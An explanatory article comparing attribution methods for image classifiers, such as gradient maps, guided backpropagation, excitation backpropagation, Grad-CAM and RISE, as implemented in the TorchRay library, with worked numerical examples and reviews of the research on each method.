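# Comparing attribution methods for image classifiers: backpropagation, random masks and extremal perturbation

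## What an attribution map is and how methods come to be compared

An attribution method scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. For an image classifier, which sorts pictures into classes such as "French bulldog" or "ostrich", the parts are pixels or small patches of pixels. The grid of scores for one picture is an attribution map. The map can be drawn in shades of grey or in colour as a heatmap, where bright areas have high scores.

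Researchers have proposed many attribution methods since the early 2010s. Their papers commonly show the heatmaps in a row, one per method, as if they were competing answers to the same question, even though the methods compute different quantities. Those quantities are also converted several times before being displayed as heatmaps.

### The classifier and its numbers

Most of these methods come from work on convolutional neural networks. Such a network takes in a picture as a block of numbers. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels is a block of 150,528 numbers. The network passes this block through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input, and each filter produces one channel, a grid recording how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each place. A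 ReLU layer usually follows and replaces every negative number with zero. Pooling layers shrink the grids along the way, so late layers have coarse grids, and they also have many channels. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations.

The last layer outputs one number per class, the class score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k, where z stands for the scores. The difference between score and probability matters when a picture has two animals in it. Suppose the dog's score and the cat's score are both 10 and every other class is negligible, so each animal has a probability of one half. If hiding the cat lowers the cat's score to 7 and leaves the dog's at 10, the dog's probability rises to 0.95. The cat's pixels therefore have a large effect on the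 dog's probability but none on its score. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use the score before softmax.

The last idea needed here is the gradient, which consists of one derivative for each of the 150,528 input numbers. Each derivative is the rate at which the class score would rise if that number rose slightly and the rest stayed the same. Backpropagation computes all of these derivatives in one pass, applying the chain rule at each layer from the class score back to the input. The same pass also gives the derivative for every activation along the way. A derivative only describes the effect of tiny changes. A patch of fur may have a gradient close to zero because the score has levelled off there, yet hiding the whole patch could lower the score a great deal.

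### What the maps are for

Facebook Research's *Attribution* defines the problem as finding which part of the input "is responsible for the value computed by a predictor". People typically want to know this when they suspect that a model relies on the background. A network that labels ostriches correctly might be using the dry grass behind them, and its accuracy would not reveal this if the test pictures had dry grass too. An attribution map with high values on the grass would be a warning. Developers also use attribution when a model produces unexpected output, a use listed in Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Captum*, which announces another library of attribution methods.

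When Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi kept part of a picture sharp and blurred the rest, the foreground (for an ostrich) or a distinctive part (a dog's nose) was usually enough to maintain the class score. This is evidence that the network can classify an image without the background. Finding out whether the background alone would also produce a high score would take a separate test.

People compare attribution methods with each other because nobody has a correct map to check them against. Fong and colleagues complain that most methods do not start from a definition of what makes a region important. The methods' inventors justify the maps afterwards, by showing that the bright areas coincide with objects or that altering those areas changes the output a lot. Agreement with the object supports a map only if the network used the object, which is what the person worried about dry grass wanted to find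 out.

### Two families of methods

Backpropagation methods send a signal from the class score back through the network and read it at the input or an intermediate layer. Most are fast because they need only one forward and one backward pass. The gradient method, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman published in 2014, uses unmodified backpropagation and takes the size of the derivative at each pixel. Deconvolution instead passes only the positive part of the signal back through each ReLU. Guided backpropagation also requires the ReLU's input to have been positive on the forward pass. Excitation backpropagation divides the signal at each layer among the inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, and a contrastive variant subtracts a signal representing the competing classes. Linear approximation multiplies each activation by its gradient and adds the products across channels. Grad-CAM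 also combines activations with gradients, usually at the last convolutional layer, but it first averages the gradient over each channel, and it sets negative totals to zero.

When a method changes the backward rule of a layer, the signal that reaches the input is no longer the derivative of any particular function. Facebook Research calls it a pseudo-gradient. Guided backpropagation is one such method, so its maps are in different units from gradient maps, even where the two look alike.

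Perturbation methods alter the picture and measure how the class score changes. The simplest version blacks out one patch at a time. RISE hides parts of the picture with thousands of random masks, which are grids of values from 0 to 1 that set how much of each pixel to keep. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high. Extremal perturbation blurs everything outside a region of fixed area and searches for the region that gives the highest class score.

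Backpropagation methods are mostly classed as "white-box", meaning that they use knowledge of the network's structure, and perturbation methods as "black-box", meaning that they treat the network as a function with an input and an output. RISE is a black-box method in this sense, since it uses only input images and output scores and would work on a classifier behind a web service. Extremal perturbation fits the label badly because it uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the mask, which is computed by backpropagation through the network. If each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image is either kept or blurred, there are 2 to the power of 50,176 possible masks, far too many to try. The method therefore starts from one mask and adjusts it in hundreds of small steps, using the gradient to find the direction that raises the score.

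Facebook Research acknowledge in a footnote that extremal perturbation and the gradient method both straddle the boundary between the two families. Both methods require a gradient, which one could in principle estimate without access to the model's layers, but in practice their software computes it by backpropagation. These two methods therefore need the same access to the model despite being placed in opposite families, while RISE and extremal perturbation need different access despite sharing one. The family names are useful for navigating the literature but are a poor guide to which methods a given user can run.

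### TorchRay

Anyone who wants to compare methods first has to get them all working on the same network. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) built a toolkit called iNNvestigate for this purpose. They describe systematic comparison as a major effort because so many methods lacked a reference implementation. TorchRay, an add-on to the widely used neural network software PyTorch, addresses the same problem. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi released it in 2019 with the paper that introduced extremal perturbation. Fong and Vedaldi, then at the University of Oxford and Facebook AI Research, were the main developers, according to the TorchRay README.

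The library contains the eight methods above: gradient, deconvolution, guided backpropagation, excitation backpropagation, linear approximation and Grad-CAM in one group, and RISE and extremal perturbation in the other. It also includes the pointing game, a test of whether a map's highest point falls on the object, and loaders for the picture collections and networks used in earlier papers. Facebook Research's *Benchmarking* has a table of pointing-game results for nearly all of the methods. The people who wrote the shared code and ran the comparison also invented one of the methods compared. The code is public, so others can check whether it gives that method an advantage.

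Nobody maintains TorchRay any longer. Facebook Research archived the repository on 8 September 2021, making it read-only with five reports still open. Three concern the code for excitation backpropagation, including one about scoring its contrastive variant in the pointing game. The package can still be installed, and Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage*, a directory of software dependencies, lists medical-imaging projects and the evaluation toolkit OpenXAI among its dependents.

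TorchRay's age can affect the results of a comparison as well as the library's convenience. When one of its backpropagation methods meets a layer type for which it has no special rule, it uses ordinary backpropagation without warning. Guided backpropagation has a special rule only for ReLU. On a newer network that uses a different non-linear function, the function called "guided backprop" would therefore return the plain gradient, and a comparison would show perfect agreement between guided backpropagation and the gradient method.

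A user starting today would more likely pick the PyTorch library Captum, whose repository was active in August 2025 according to Ecosyste.ms. Captum has Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and patch-by-patch occlusion, but its list of algorithms doesn't include RISE, excitation backpropagation or extremal perturbation. TorchRay is still convenient to study because it puts all of these methods behind one interface, in a small amount of code that no longer changes.

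### One picture, two animals

TorchRay includes a demonstration in which one function loads a network and a picture, the user runs a method, and a second function draws the result beside the picture. The network is VGG16, an older design with sixteen layers of trainable weights, already trained on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training pictures, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. PyTorch lists VGG16's accuracy as 71.6 per cent for the top guess and 90.4 per cent for the top five. The picture, from Wikimedia, shows a dog and a cat. The loading function shrinks it, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and standardises its colours.

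Two class numbers go with the picture, 245 and 285, which comments in Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.benchmark* label "bulldog" and "persian cat". The second label is wrong. ImageNet numbering starts at 0, as in WekaDeeplearning4j's *IMAGENET 1000 Class List*, and counting on from French bulldog at 245 in *imagenet classes* puts Persian cat at 283 and Egyptian cat at 285. Anyone who runs the demonstration for class 285 therefore gets a map for "Egyptian cat", whatever breed is in the picture. This is harmless for learning the software, but in a published comparison every cat map would explain a different class from the one in its caption.

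The picture is more useful than a portrait of a dog because it also contains a cat. If a method explains the class score and not just the picture, its map for the dog class should differ from its map for the cat class. Some methods fail this basic test. Fong and colleagues cite earlier work in which certain backpropagation methods produced the same map whichever output the researchers selected. TorchRay's documentation runs both classes only for extremal perturbation. For the other methods it runs only the dog class, so a reader cannot tell from those pictures alone whether a map shows the evidence for "bulldog" or whatever stands out in the scene.

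A method will also return a map for any of the other 998 classes, including "tench", even though the image contains no fish. The heatmap alone does not show whether the score for that class was high or low.

### From raw signal to printed picture

Computing and displaying an attribution map takes seven stages. In TorchRay, a single routine performs the first five for the backpropagation methods, and the plotting function performs the last two.

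1. The user chooses a target, normally one class score. Some variants use a difference instead, such as the dog's score minus the highest score of any other class, and that changes what the map is about.
2. The user chooses the saliency layer, the layer of the network at which to read off the map. The default is the input picture itself.
3. The software reduces the channels to one number per location. TorchRay's default is the largest absolute value. For a pixel whose gradients in red, green and blue are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, this gives 0.5, whereas adding them up would give −0.2.
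4. If the grid is coarser than the picture, the software may enlarge it to the picture's size, usually by blending neighbouring values.
5. It may then smooth the map with a Gaussian filter, which averages each value with those around it.
6. For display, it rescales the values. TorchRay applies min-max scaling to each map separately: it subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so that every map runs from 0 to 1, however large or small its numbers were.
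7. A colour scale turns the values into shades. TorchRay uses grey, and other software often uses a rainbow.

The perturbation methods avoid some of this because a mask already has one value per location. But they have their own settings: how many random masks to draw, how large a region to look for, and whether to blur the hidden part or turn it black. Extremal perturbation returns a map that is close to an outline, with nearly all values at 0 or 1, while the other methods return graded maps.

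Any of these stages can make two heatmaps look different, and the stage the method is named after may have little to do with it. TorchRay's gradient example reads its map at the input, with one value for each of the 50,176 pixels, and the result is a fine speckle. Its Grad-CAM example reads its map at the last convolutional layer, where the grid is 14 by 14, and leaves resizing off, so the result is a mosaic of 196 large squares. Turning resizing on smooths the mosaic into rounded blobs. The map then appears to locate the dog with much more certainty, although the network, the class and all 196 values are the same.

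## How the backpropagation methods compute their maps

A backpropagation method starts at the top of the network with a 1 on the chosen class and a 0 on every other class, and sends this signal down layer by layer. The gradient method, guided backpropagation and deconvolution (usually called DeConvNet) differ only at the ReLU layers. At a convolutional layer, all three multiply the signal by the layer's weight matrix with its rows and columns swapped. At a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, they return the signal to the position that held that value.

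### Three rules for passing a ReLU

For a single ReLU unit, x is the input on the forward pass, and p is the signal that reaches the unit from the layer above on the backward pass.

- The gradient method passes p on if x was positive, and otherwise passes 0.
- DeConvNet passes p on if p is positive, and otherwise passes 0.
- Guided backpropagation passes p on only if x and p are both positive.

The gradient method uses the ordinary derivative of each ReLU. A ReLU outputs a positive input unchanged, so a small change in the input changes the output by the same amount. If the input is negative, the output is 0 and a small change has no effect. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) also shows how gradient maps relate to DeConvNet.

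Four units are enough to tell the rules apart:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input x | 3 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Incoming signal p | −2 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| Gradient passes | −2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| DeConvNet passes | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Unit 1 was active, and its signal of −2 means that raising its output would lower the class score. Only the gradient method keeps this evidence against the class. Unit 2 was inactive, so no small change to its input could affect the score, but DeConvNet still passes back its signal of 4. Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal from unit 3.

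### Why DeConvNet and guided backpropagation give crisp maps

On a photograph, the gradient method produces speckle, while guided backpropagation produces something like a pencil drawing of the object. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, traced this effect to setting negative signals to zero during the backward pass. They combined four ReLU rules with two pooling rules and tested the eight resulting backward passes on a photograph of a trilobite. Only the passes that set negative signals to zero recovered the animal's edges. Their own hybrid, DeSaliNet, uses the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. It still produced recognisable edges when they sent the signal to the centre of each pooling window instead of the position of the largest value.

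They also tested how much the map depends on the unit it is supposed to explain. They recorded which ReLUs were on and which position had the maximum in each pooling window during one forward pass. Keeping these records fixed, they started the backward signal from the most active unit, from another unit picked at random, or from a random positive mixture of all units. The maps barely differed, especially when the signal started in a deep layer. Apparently the records determine most of the map, and they are the same for every class because they come from a single forward pass.

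These records contain a good deal of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct a picture from a classifier's output plus its records. The error was 36 per cent lower with the pooling positions than with the ReLU records, and using both reduced it by a further 15 per cent.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained the effect mathematically, beginning with a network that has learned nothing. It has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the class scores. Every weight is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. For one patch y of the picture, the signal that comes back is, up to scale,

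sum over filters i of h(v_i) × w_i × [w_i · y > 0].

Here w_i is a filter, v_i is the weight that connects it to the chosen class, and w_i · y is the filter's response to the patch. The bracket equals 1 if that response is positive and 0 if not. The gradient method uses h(v) = v. Guided backpropagation and DeConvNet both use h(v) = max(v, 0), but DeConvNet omits the bracket.

A two-pixel example shows what the bracket does. Let the patch be (1, 0), bright then dark, and let the filters be (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively, and they add up to (2, 0), the patch at twice the brightness, whereas all four filters add up to (0, 0). The same happens with larger patches and random filters, because the filters that respond positively all have a positive component along the patch, while their components in other directions are spread evenly and cancel.

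The class enters the formula only through v. Under guided backpropagation, every multiplier is positive or zero, and over hundreds of filters the multipliers average out to the same constant whichever class the user picked. The result is close to the patch itself, and the overlapping patches together reproduce the photograph. Under the gradient method, the multipliers are negative as often as positive, so the copies of the patch cancel and leave noise. The copies also cancel in DeConvNet, because without the bracket it includes filters that point away from the patch. Max-pooling changes this because it mostly selects positions where the filter responded, which has nearly the same effect as the bracket. The selection is never perfect, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the odd textures in DeConvNet maps.

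One test of the theory used a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat and the other two methods produced noise. Adding max-pooling made the cat appear in the DeConvNet map as well. In a VGG16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet both reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. None of these networks had been trained, so a sharp, cat-shaped map is not evidence that a network has learned to recognise cats.

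The small size of the filters also matters. If each hidden unit receives the whole image as input, the sum needs far more units before the noise averages out. Such a network with 70,000 hidden units reproduced a shrunken image less well than the convolutional network did with 64 filters.

Trained networks are harder to analyse because their weights are no longer random. Early filters respond mainly to edges, so flat patches disappear from the map, and later layers remove more, so the background fades. The class remains irrelevant only if the fully connected layers near the top also send back nearly the same signal for every class. To support this, Nie and colleagues show that two units in VGG16's first fully connected layer have almost the same histogram of weights. This is weak support, because a histogram counts how many weights have each size but not which connections they belong to, so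 two units with matching histograms can respond to quite different things. The argument for trained networks therefore depends on experiments.

### The dog and the cat

The picture of two animals allows a direct test of how the chosen class affects the map. The maps for TorchRay's classes 245 and 285 use the same forward pass, so the ReLU records and pooling positions are identical and only the starting signal differs.

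In the earlier example of four units with forward inputs (3, −1, 2, −2), suppose the signal (−2, 4, 5, −1) came from the dog class and the cat class sends (2, 3, 5, −4). Unit 1 might respond to slit pupils, which count for the cat and against the dog, and unit 3 to fur, which both animals have. The gradient method passes (−2, 0, 5, 0) for the dog and (2, 0, 5, 0) for the cat, a difference of 4 at unit 1. Guided backpropagation passes (0, 0, 5, 0) and (2, 0, 5, 0), a difference of only 2. The clamp has halved the difference between the classes while leaving the signal for fur unchanged. VGG16 has fifteen ReLU layers, and this kind of loss can occur at each one.

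Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show this on a real picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, where the guided maps for the two classes are nearly identical. They also showed 43 crowd workers maps of pictures containing exactly two labelled kinds of object, and asked which of the two each map depicted. Workers chose correctly for 44 per cent of guided maps and 53 per cent of DeConvNet maps, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

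Nie and colleagues measured the same thing without human judges. For each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, they picked two classes at random and computed the distance between the two classes' maps (the square root of the summed squared pixel differences). The average distance was much larger for the gradient method than for DeConvNet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly affected the DeConvNet and guided backpropagation maps.

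This is good evidence against the two crisp methods but much weaker evidence for the gradient method, because a large distance shows that the map depends on the chosen class but not that it marks the right animal. The gradient maps were also far apart in the VGG16 with random weights, where the classes mean nothing, and two unrelated patches of noise are far apart too.

The two papers disagree about gradient maps. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as having already observed that these maps are sensitive to class, but Mahendran and Vedaldi write that the gradient map, like the hybrid's, picks out whatever foreground object the network detected, regardless of the class unit chosen. Both findings could be true, because individual pixels of a speckled map can change completely from one class to the other while the speckle as a whole still covers the same animal. A pixel-by-pixel comparison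 of the dog and cat maps would then show sensitivity to class, but a comparison of where their bright regions lie would not.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation test fits this reading. They used the maps to cut foreground objects out of 4,276 photographs in 445 categories, only 215 of which were among the network's training classes. With AlexNet, an older network than VGG16, the gradient cut-outs overlapped the true outlines by 57 per cent and the hybrid's by 56 per cent. DeConvNet's 48 per cent was little better than the 46 per cent for a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. Gradient and guided maps are therefore useful for finding the main object, even when they are poor at showing why the network classified it as a bulldog.

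### Excitation backpropagation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, replaced the derivative with a system of shares. The chosen class starts with a share of 1. Each unit then divides its share among its inputs in proportion to the input's activation times its weight, and inputs with negative weights get nothing:

share of input j = a_j × max(w_j, 0) / sum over all inputs k of a_k × max(w_k, 0).

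Suppose a unit has inputs (2, 1, 4) and weights (1, 2, −1). The positive products of input and weight are 2 and 2, which total 4, so the shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The third input is the largest, but it receives no share because its weight is negative.

The shares add up to one because each is a contribution divided by the total. An input that feeds several units receives a share from each. Suppose one unit holds 0.6 of the overall signal and divides it in the proportions 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while a second unit holds 0.4 and divides it in the proportions 0.25, 0 and 0.75. The three inputs then receive 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, 0.3 + 0 = 0.3, and 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. The total stays at one in every layer, except where a unit has no positive contributions and its share is lost. Zhang and colleagues interpret a share as the probability that a random walk from the class down through the network passes through that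 unit.

Shares make sense only if the activations are not negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, but pixel values can be after colour standardisation. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop at an intermediate layer and sum the shares over its channels to get one number per location.

Repeated sharing tends to blur the difference between classes. Suppose the dog class divides its signal between two units as (0.7, 0.3) and the cat class as (0.4, 0.6). If the first unit divides its share between two lower units as (0.6, 0.4) and the second as (0.5, 0.5), the dog's signal becomes (0.57, 0.43) and the cat's (0.54, 0.46). The gap between the classes at each unit shrinks from 0.3 to 0.03 in one layer. Convolutional layers limit the blurring across the image because each unit passes its share only to a small neighbourhood. But in Zhang and colleagues' image of an elephant and a zebra, the map for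 "elephant" also highlights the zebra.

To deal with this, the contrastive variant adds a "non-elephant" unit, whose weights are those of the elephant unit with their signs reversed. It computes the shares for both units and subtracts the non-elephant shares from the elephant shares. With the inputs (2, 1, 4) and weights (1, 2, −1) from before, the elephant shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0). The reversed weights (−1, −2, 1) give (0, 0, 1), so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, −1). The usual rule then carries this difference down through the remaining layers. If the three units divide their shares between a left and a right location as (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), the left location gets 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the right gets 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.4. A final clamp sets the negative value to 0. The plain method gives 0.7 and 0.3, so the contrastive map drops the right location, which the plain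 map keeps.

The variant uses no other class's weights, although Facebook Research describes it as contrasting one class with all the others. For the bulldog, the subtracted signal represents whatever lowers the bulldog score, so the cat disappears from the map only to the extent that cat features lower that score.

The subtraction helps with crowded scenes. With the GoogLeNet network, it raised Zhang and colleagues' pointing-game accuracy from 60.4 to 72.3 per cent on the harder pictures of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. But when the task was to draw a box around the main object of an ImageNet picture, it raised the error from 38.7 to 57.0 per cent, because the contrastive map usually marks only the most distinctive part of an object.

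Zhang and colleagues tried the same subtraction on other methods. It is useless for the gradient method, because reversing the weights only reverses the map's sign, so the magnitudes are equal and subtracting them leaves nothing. For DeConvNet, it raised accuracy on the same hard pictures from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent. If a DeConvNet map were merely a redrawing of the picture, as Nie and colleagues conclude, subtracting two of them should not help to find the right object. The map seems more likely to contain a faint class signal under a much stronger drawing that all classes share.

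### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the unmodified backward rules to compute the gradient back to a late convolutional layer, then combines that gradient with the layer's activations in three steps.

1. For each channel k, average the gradient of the class score over all positions. The result is the channel weight, α_k.
2. At each position, multiply every channel's activation by its channel weight and add up the products.
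3. Set negative totals to 0.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, written here row by row. The first channel has activations (4, 0 / 2, 0) and gradients (0.5, 0.1 / 0.3, 0.3) for the dog class, so its weight, the mean gradient, is 0.3. The second has activations (0, 3 / 1, 1) and gradients (−0.4, −0.2 / 0, −0.2), so its weight is −0.2. The weighted sum of the activations is (1.2, −0.6 / 0.4, −0.2). The clamp sets the negative values to zero, which leaves (1.2, 0 / 0.4, 0), so the dog map is bright on the left.

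If the cat class gives the same channels weights of −0.1 and 0.5, the weighted sum becomes (−0.4, 1.5 / 0.3, 0.5), and the clamped map is brightest at the top right. The activations have not changed; the class affects the map only through the channel weights. These weights keep their signs until the last step, so Grad-CAM can separate two animals that guided backpropagation merges. In Selvaraju and colleagues' picture of the boxer and the tiger cat, each class's map covers only that animal.

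Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient into one weight for the whole picture, so all the information about position comes from the activations. If a channel's gradient is 1 on the dog's face and −1 on the cat's, the average is 0 and the channel contributes nothing to the map, although it matters in both places. Linear approximation avoids this because it uses each position's own gradient. In the example above, its map for the dog is (2.0, −0.6 / 0.6, −0.2). Facebook Research summarise Grad-CAM as a clamped product of activation and gradient, which leaves out the averaging and would describe linear approximation with a clamp.

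The clamp also discards evidence against the dog, such as the −0.6 at the top right. Selvaraju and colleagues recover this evidence by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging, which in this example gives (0, 0.6 / 0, 0.2). They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those areas should raise the network's confidence in the dog class.

On VGG16 the map is coarse, with one value for each 16-by-16-pixel block of the picture. It covers only the end of the network, and Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, consider this point essential to any fair comparison. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge the map and multiply it by the guided backpropagation map to produce Guided Grad-CAM. With these combined maps, the crowd workers identified the right category 61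 per cent of the time. The combined cat map is poor evidence that the network used the cat's stripes, although Selvaraju and colleagues say they matter for predicting "tiger cat". The stripes come from guided backpropagation, which would draw them for almost any class, and Grad-CAM supplies only the region.

Selvaraju and colleagues also altered the boxer-and-cat picture imperceptibly, so that VGG16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM's map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, and they count this as robustness. Nie and colleagues counted a similar lack of change against guided backpropagation, but they looked at the network's top class, which had changed from panda to busby, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues kept the class fixed. Grad-CAM's result is useful for finding the dog but not for explaining why the network now predicts "airliner",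 since the "boxer" map doesn't show that the prediction has changed.

### Units and signs

The raw numbers, before any rescaling for display, measure different things:

| Method | Raw value | Unit | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the class score changes | Score per unit of pixel value | Yes |
| DeConvNet, guided backpropagation | Modified backward signal | None with a clear meaning | Yes, at the pixels |
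| Excitation backpropagation | Share of a total of 1 | None (a proportion) | No |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | Difference between two shares | None (a proportion) | Only before the final clamp |
| Linear approximation | Activation times gradient | Score | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Activation times averaged gradient | Score | Only before the final clamp |

If the gradient at a pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 should raise the class score by about 0.005. A guided backpropagation value can't be used to predict the change in score this way.

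Guided backpropagation can produce negative values even though it clamps the signal at every ReLU. The signal still passes through one convolutional layer below the lowest ReLU, and that layer has both positive and negative weights. For example, a signal of 5 multiplied by weights of 0.4 and −0.2 reaches the pixels as 2 and −1. Captum returns these signed values, whereas TorchRay takes their absolute values by default.

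Grad-CAM's values have an exact meaning in networks where only an average over positions and a single layer of class weights follow the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the unclamped map adds up to the class score, apart from any constant term, so each value is that location's contribution to the score. VGG16 has three fully connected layers after its last convolutional layer, so its map does not add up to the class score in this way.

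Doubling all the weights and constant terms in the final layer doubles every class score and keeps their order the same. Because the methods use different units, the gradient, guided and Grad-CAM values also double, but the excitation shares do not change. For the same reason, the excitation maps for "tench" and "bulldog" each add up to one, however low the tench score is.

### Networks without ReLUs

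TorchRay applies a ReLU rule without editing the network, by temporarily replacing the functions that compute the ReLU. PyTorch networks normally call torch.relu, or torch.relu_ to overwrite the input. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.common* swaps both for a substitute while the method runs and restores them afterwards. The substitute gives the same output on the forward pass, so the class score does not change, and applies the method's own rule on the backward pass. The guided rule in Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.guided_backprop* sets the signal to 0 wherever the forward input was negative, then sets any remaining negative values to 0. For DeConvNet, Facebook's code only sets negative signal values to 0, regardless of the forward input.

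Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence of vectors called tokens, usually use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is a smooth function that multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With no ReLU to replace, TorchRay's guided backpropagation and DeConvNet functions both return the plain gradient map.

In the four-unit example, the inputs are 3, −1, 2 and −2, where the slope of GELU is about 1.01, −0.08, 1.09 and −0.09. With the incoming signal (−2, 4, 5, −1), all three methods would pass on the same values, roughly (−2.0, −0.3, 5.4, 0.1). Guided backpropagation is designed to remove evidence against the class, but the −2.0 at unit 1 would remain.

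TorchRay prints no warning, but Facebook Research's documentation says that leaving backpropagation unchanged may be inappropriate for new kinds of layer. Its DeConvNet page adds that networks with other non-linear functions may need further modifications. The guided backpropagation page has no such caveat.

Captum has the same weakness. It also attaches its rule only to ReLUs defined as separate layer objects, so it misses those written as plain function calls, which TorchRay handles. Captum's documentation includes a warning about this, but at run time Captum prints a message that it is setting hooks on ReLU activations even if the network has none.

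Users can detect the problem by subtracting the gradient map from the guided map. If the difference is exactly zero everywhere, the software replaced no ReLUs. The problem is harder to detect in networks that mix ReLUs with other activation functions. MobileNetV3, for instance, has ReLUs in its early blocks and a different activation function in many later ones, so its "guided" map would follow the guided rule in only part of the network but would still differ from the gradient map.

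Excitation backpropagation also has difficulty with transformers, because many of their layers receive inputs that a normalisation step has centred near zero, so some of them are negative. For example, with inputs (2, −1) and weights (1, 1), the products are 2 and −1 and their total is 1. Dividing each product by the total gives shares of 2 and −1, which add up to one but are not valid proportions. Zhang and colleagues propose shifting the activations upwards for functions with a fixed minimum, which would cover GELU but not the normalised inputs.

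*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, including the gradient method and Grad-CAM but not DeConvNet, guided backpropagation or excitation backpropagation. It adapts Grad-CAM to transformers by arranging the patch tokens of the final block back into a grid. Many vision transformers compute the class scores from one extra token, the class token, and do not use the patch tokens that leave the final block. The gradient at those outputs is zero, so Grad-CAM would return a blank map there. In these models, Grad-CAM has to read the patch tokens earlier, before the final block mixes them into the class token.

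## How RISE estimates importance from random masks

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) gives each pixel the average class score over the masked copies of an image in which that pixel is visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) designed it for networks whose layers the user cannot inspect. RISE sends no signal back through the layers, so it avoids the problems that GELUs and class tokens cause for backpropagation methods.

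### From random grids to a map

For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the procedure with the original settings is as follows.

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Set each cell to 1 (keep) with probability 0.5, and otherwise to 0 (hide).
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending neighbouring values so that kept areas fade gradually into hidden ones. Each cell is now 32 pixels wide.
3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, which shifts the cell boundaries by up to 32 pixels in each direction.
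4. Multiply the picture by this mask, run the network and record the class score.
5. Repeat with thousands of masks, then average the masks, weighting each by its score.

Petsiuk and colleagues start from a coarse grid because hiding scattered single pixels can make a network's output change erratically, and because there would be too many possible pixel masks for a sample to represent. A 7 by 7 grid still allows 2⁴⁹ patterns, about 560 trillion, so sampling remains necessary.

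The value of the map at pixel λ is

S(λ) = 1 / (E[M] × N) × sum over masks i of f(I ⊙ M_i) × M_i(λ).

N is the number of masks, M_i(λ) is the value of mask i at the pixel λ, and f(I ⊙ M_i) is the score when image I is multiplied by that mask. E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5.

Suppose there are only four masks. Two keep the pixel and give scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two hide it and give 0.4 and 0.2. The masks that hide the pixel have a value of 0 there, so their scores add nothing and the sum is 1.6. The divisor is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the result is 0.8, the mean of 0.9 and 0.7. With thousands of masks, the divisor is close to the number of masks that keep the pixel, so the formula estimates the expected score given that the pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this interpretation is exact only when every mask value is 0 or 1. Enlarging the grid creates values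 in between, so a mask that keeps a quarter of a pixel's brightness adds a quarter of its score to the sum.

### Settings in the paper and in TorchRay

Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper network. They say only that they chose these numbers empirically. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* defaults to 8,000 masks for any network, a 7 by 7 grid, a probability of 0.5 and a random seed of 0. One call returns a map for every class, because the network scores all 1,000 classes for each masked picture. The bulldog map and the cat map therefore come from the same 8,000 runs of the network.

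Petsiuk and colleagues weight each mask by the class probability, whereas TorchRay weights it by a sigmoid of the raw class score z, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). In the earlier example of a dog and a cat that both score 10, hiding the cat raises the dog's softmax probability from 0.5 to 0.95 but leaves its sigmoid unchanged, so the cat's pixels count against the dog only with the softmax. The sigmoid also flattens maps for objects that the network recognises easily. If a mask lowers the dog's score from 10 to 7, for example, the weight falls only from 0.99995 to 0.9991.

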